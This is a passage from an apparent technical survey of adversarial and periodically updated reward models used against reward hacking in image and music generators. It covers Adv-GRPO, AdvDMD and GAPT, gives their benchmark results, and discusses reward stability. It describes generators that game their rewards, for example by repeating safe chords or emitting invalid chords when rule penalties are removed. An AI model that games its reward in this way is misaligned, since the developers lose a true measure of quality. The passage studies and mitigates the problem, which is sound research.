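An adversarial reward comes from a discriminator, so it can adapt to the generator without new judgements of quality. If the generator repeats a trick that earns high rewards, the trick becomes a sign that a sample is generated, and the discriminator can learn to penalise it.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, apply this idea to PickScore. Their method, Adv-GRPO, trains Stable Diffusion 3 with a policy gradient and compares its pictures with eight reference images per prompt from Qwen-Image, another image generator. When the generated pictures have a higher average PickScore than the references, the method treats this as a sign of reward hacking. It then fine-tunes the last two layers of PickScore's image network to rate the references higher:

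$$L(\phi)=-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{references}}\big[\log\tilde r_\phi(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[\log\big(1-\tilde r_\phi(x)\big)\big].$$

Adv-GRPO raised the generator's PickScore from 21.70 to 22.78, compared with 22.82 for Flow-GRPO. Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty reached only 21.84, so in this test updating the reward lowered the PickScore much less than the KL penalty did. Human experts preferred the image quality of Adv-GRPO to that of Flow-GRPO in 70% of comparisons.

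Another version replaces PickScore with DINO, a general-purpose image network not trained on human preferences. Mao and colleagues freeze DINO and train a small classifier on its features for the whole image and for random patches. Experts preferred the resulting images to those of the original model in 72.4% of comparisons on aesthetics. The GenEval score rose from 0.61 to 0.69 and text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.69, although neither was the training reward.

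Some of this improvement may come from the references. Qwen-Image's images contain information that Flow-GRPO doesn't have, and a discriminator can pass it to the generator even if reward hacking was never a problem. Copying the references can't be the whole explanation, because experts preferred the DINO version to a generator fine-tuned on the reference images over 70% of the time on both aesthetics and quality. A fairer test of the adversarial part would give Flow-GRPO a fixed reward that also uses the references. Mao and colleagues include one such comparison, with a fixed reward based on DINO feature similarity, and experts preferred the adversarial version on quality 66.3% of the time.

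For text accuracy, they combine the text reader's score with a fixed measure of similarity to a reference image, instead of using an adversarial reward. This kept text accuracy at 0.91, the same as Flow-GRPO, and experts preferred the aesthetics of the resulting images 85.3% of the time. So a fixed extra reward can be enough when the task reward is a program that developers can't retrain.

*AdvDMD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) brings the method to few-step generators. It builds the discriminator on the features of the fake score network that distillation already requires. The discriminator can judge noisy images, so each of the generator's four calls gets its own reward. On DPG-Bench, a test of long and detailed prompts, the four-call generator scored 84.06 with the discriminator as its only reward and 84.65 with HPS and CLIPScore as additional rewards. The 40-step original scored 84.55,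 and distillation with an ordinary adversarial loss scored 82.38.

The same paper trained a four-step generator on HPS alone, without distillation. The generator scored 0.324 on HPS, compared with 0.282 for the 40-step model, and 3.91 on DeQA, compared with 4.14. Part of the drop in DeQA may come from using fewer steps.

### An accompanist that repeats its chords

The most careful measurements of an adversarial reward come from a study of music generation. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) train a generator to play chords along with a live melody. The generator must choose each chord before it receives the melody note that the chord accompanies. The main reward comes from networks that evaluate whether the melody and chords fit together. Fixed rules penalise silence, stopping early, invalid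 output and playing the same chord more than four times in a row.

A generator trained on these rewards learned to rely on a few simple chords that fit almost any melody. One musician complained that a model trained this way "just keeps giving me the same two chords".

The method, GAPT, adds a discriminator that compares the generator's chord sequences with those in real songs. The discriminator isn't given the melody, so it learns what realistic accompaniment looks like in general. If $D$ is its estimated probability that a sequence is real, the extra reward is $-\log(1-D)$. The generator therefore gets less of this reward for dull chords, even if they fit the melody, but its chords must still fit the melody to score well on the main reward.

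The table gives results on melodies from the test set. Harmony is the share of time that the melody note belongs to the chord, and diversity estimates the effective number of distinct chord patterns.

| Chords | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| PPO without discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| PPO with discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| GRPO without discriminator | 0.459 | 16.9 |
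| GRPO with discriminator | 0.478 | 26.6 |
| Original songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost diversity with both algorithms and did not reduce harmony. Over three PPO runs, diversity averaged 25.5 with it and 20.9 without it, a difference several times the variation between runs. Harmony also rose, but only by about as much as it varied between runs, so the gain could be chance.

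Twelve experienced musicians also played with GAPT and rated it significantly higher than an earlier reinforcement-learning system for how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt. The earlier system had trained on less varied data and without a bonus for varied output, so the ratings don't measure the effect of the discriminator alone.

The other safeguards were still necessary with the discriminator. When Wu and colleagues removed the rule penalties, the generator exploited another loophole by producing sequences that weren't valid chords. Doubling the weight of the adversarial reward reduced harmony from 0.497 to 0.456 without raising diversity, because the generator relied less on the melody.

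### Keeping a moving reward stable

Updating the reward changes the objective while the generator is still being trained on it, and a PPO value function that predicted the old reward becomes inaccurate. Ackermann and colleagues found that refitting the reward after 100,000 samples worked much better than after 25,000 or 50,000, and they suspect the value function needed the longer interval to recover. LaSRO and TDM-R1 can update the reward more often partly because they don't use a value function.

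A discriminator can also become too good at detecting generated sequences. If it gives every generated sequence a 1% chance of being real, they all receive an extra reward of about 0.01, so the rewards don't indicate which changes to the generator would help. If the discriminator learns too slowly, the generator can learn to exploit its errors before further training corrects them. Developers balance the two by choosing when to update each network.

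| System | When the reward network learns |
|---|---|
| Reweighted reward model | After every 100,000 training samples |
| Adv-GRPO with PickScore | When generated images outscore the references |
| Adv-GRPO with DINO | Ten steps for each generator step |
| GAPT, first 200 PPO updates | Once for every five generator updates |
| GAPT, remaining 800 PPO updates | When its average reward over three updates exceeds 1 |
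| AdvDMD | Five steps for each generator step |

GAPT's threshold of 1 corresponds to a $D$ of 0.63, so the discriminator stays fixed until the generator fools it fairly often. The discriminator learned 40 times during the first 200 updates and only 27 times during the remaining 800. PPO's value function appeared to keep up, since the extra value it predicted closely followed the extra adversarial reward.

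Early in AdvDMD's training, the generator's pictures are poor and the discriminator's rewards are unreliable. AdvDMD therefore runs several distillation updates between policy-gradient updates, so that both networks reach a basic level of performance before the rewards have much influence on training.

Adv-GRPO's rule for when to fine-tune PickScore may restrain the reward network less than it appears to. Mao and colleagues report that the generated images outscored the references throughout training. If so, the condition for fine-tuning was nearly always met, and the small learning rate probably did more than the rule to keep the reward stable.

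### When the generator chooses what gets measured

Casper, Davies and colleagues object that joint training lets the generator shape the data that trains its own reward model. The generator produces more samples with features that the reward model scores too high and stops producing samples with features that it scores too low. Errors can then build up, because the generator no longer produces the alternatives that would reveal them.

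Measuring the target reward separately partly answers this objection, because the generator affects which samples are labelled but not the labels themselves. If the surrogate overrates a feature, the generator produces it often, so the measurements soon show its true reward. In the one-number example, the generator's move towards 5 produces the failures above 3 that correct the surrogate.

Features that the surrogate underrates are harder to recover. Suppose a reference model draws three kinds of picture equally often, and labels on one kind give the surrogate no information about the others.

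| Picture | Target reward | Surrogate at first | Surrogate after measuring A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

At $\beta=0.1$, the best generator for the first surrogate draws B 88% of the time, so the surrogate's rating of B soon falls to the correct value. The generator then mostly draws A, but it still draws C 4% of the time. About 64% of groups of 24 samples contain at least one C, so the surrogate learns C's true reward, and the generator ends up drawing C 95% of the time. At $\beta=0.01$, the best generator for the corrected surrogate draws C with a probability of only about one in ten trillion, so C's reward is never measured and the generator keeps drawing A.

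Anchoring the generator strongly enough to a varied reference model limits exploitation of the surrogate's errors and also keeps the data supplied with samples that the surrogate underrates. Developers can also measure some samples from the reference model throughout training, keep older measurements when they refit the surrogate, or, as SEIKO does, add a bonus for unfamiliar samples.

These measures don't help if the generator supplies the labels as well as the samples. In SAIL's DPP version, the generator's implicit reward labels its new answers, and Mutual-Taught also takes its feedback from the generator's updates. An adversarial reward is less exposed to this problem because the generator can't change the reference samples, but the references show only what existing samples look like. A picture that is better than all of them can lose reward for being different. In both cases, the developer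 needs measurements from outside the training loop to tell whether the samples are improving.
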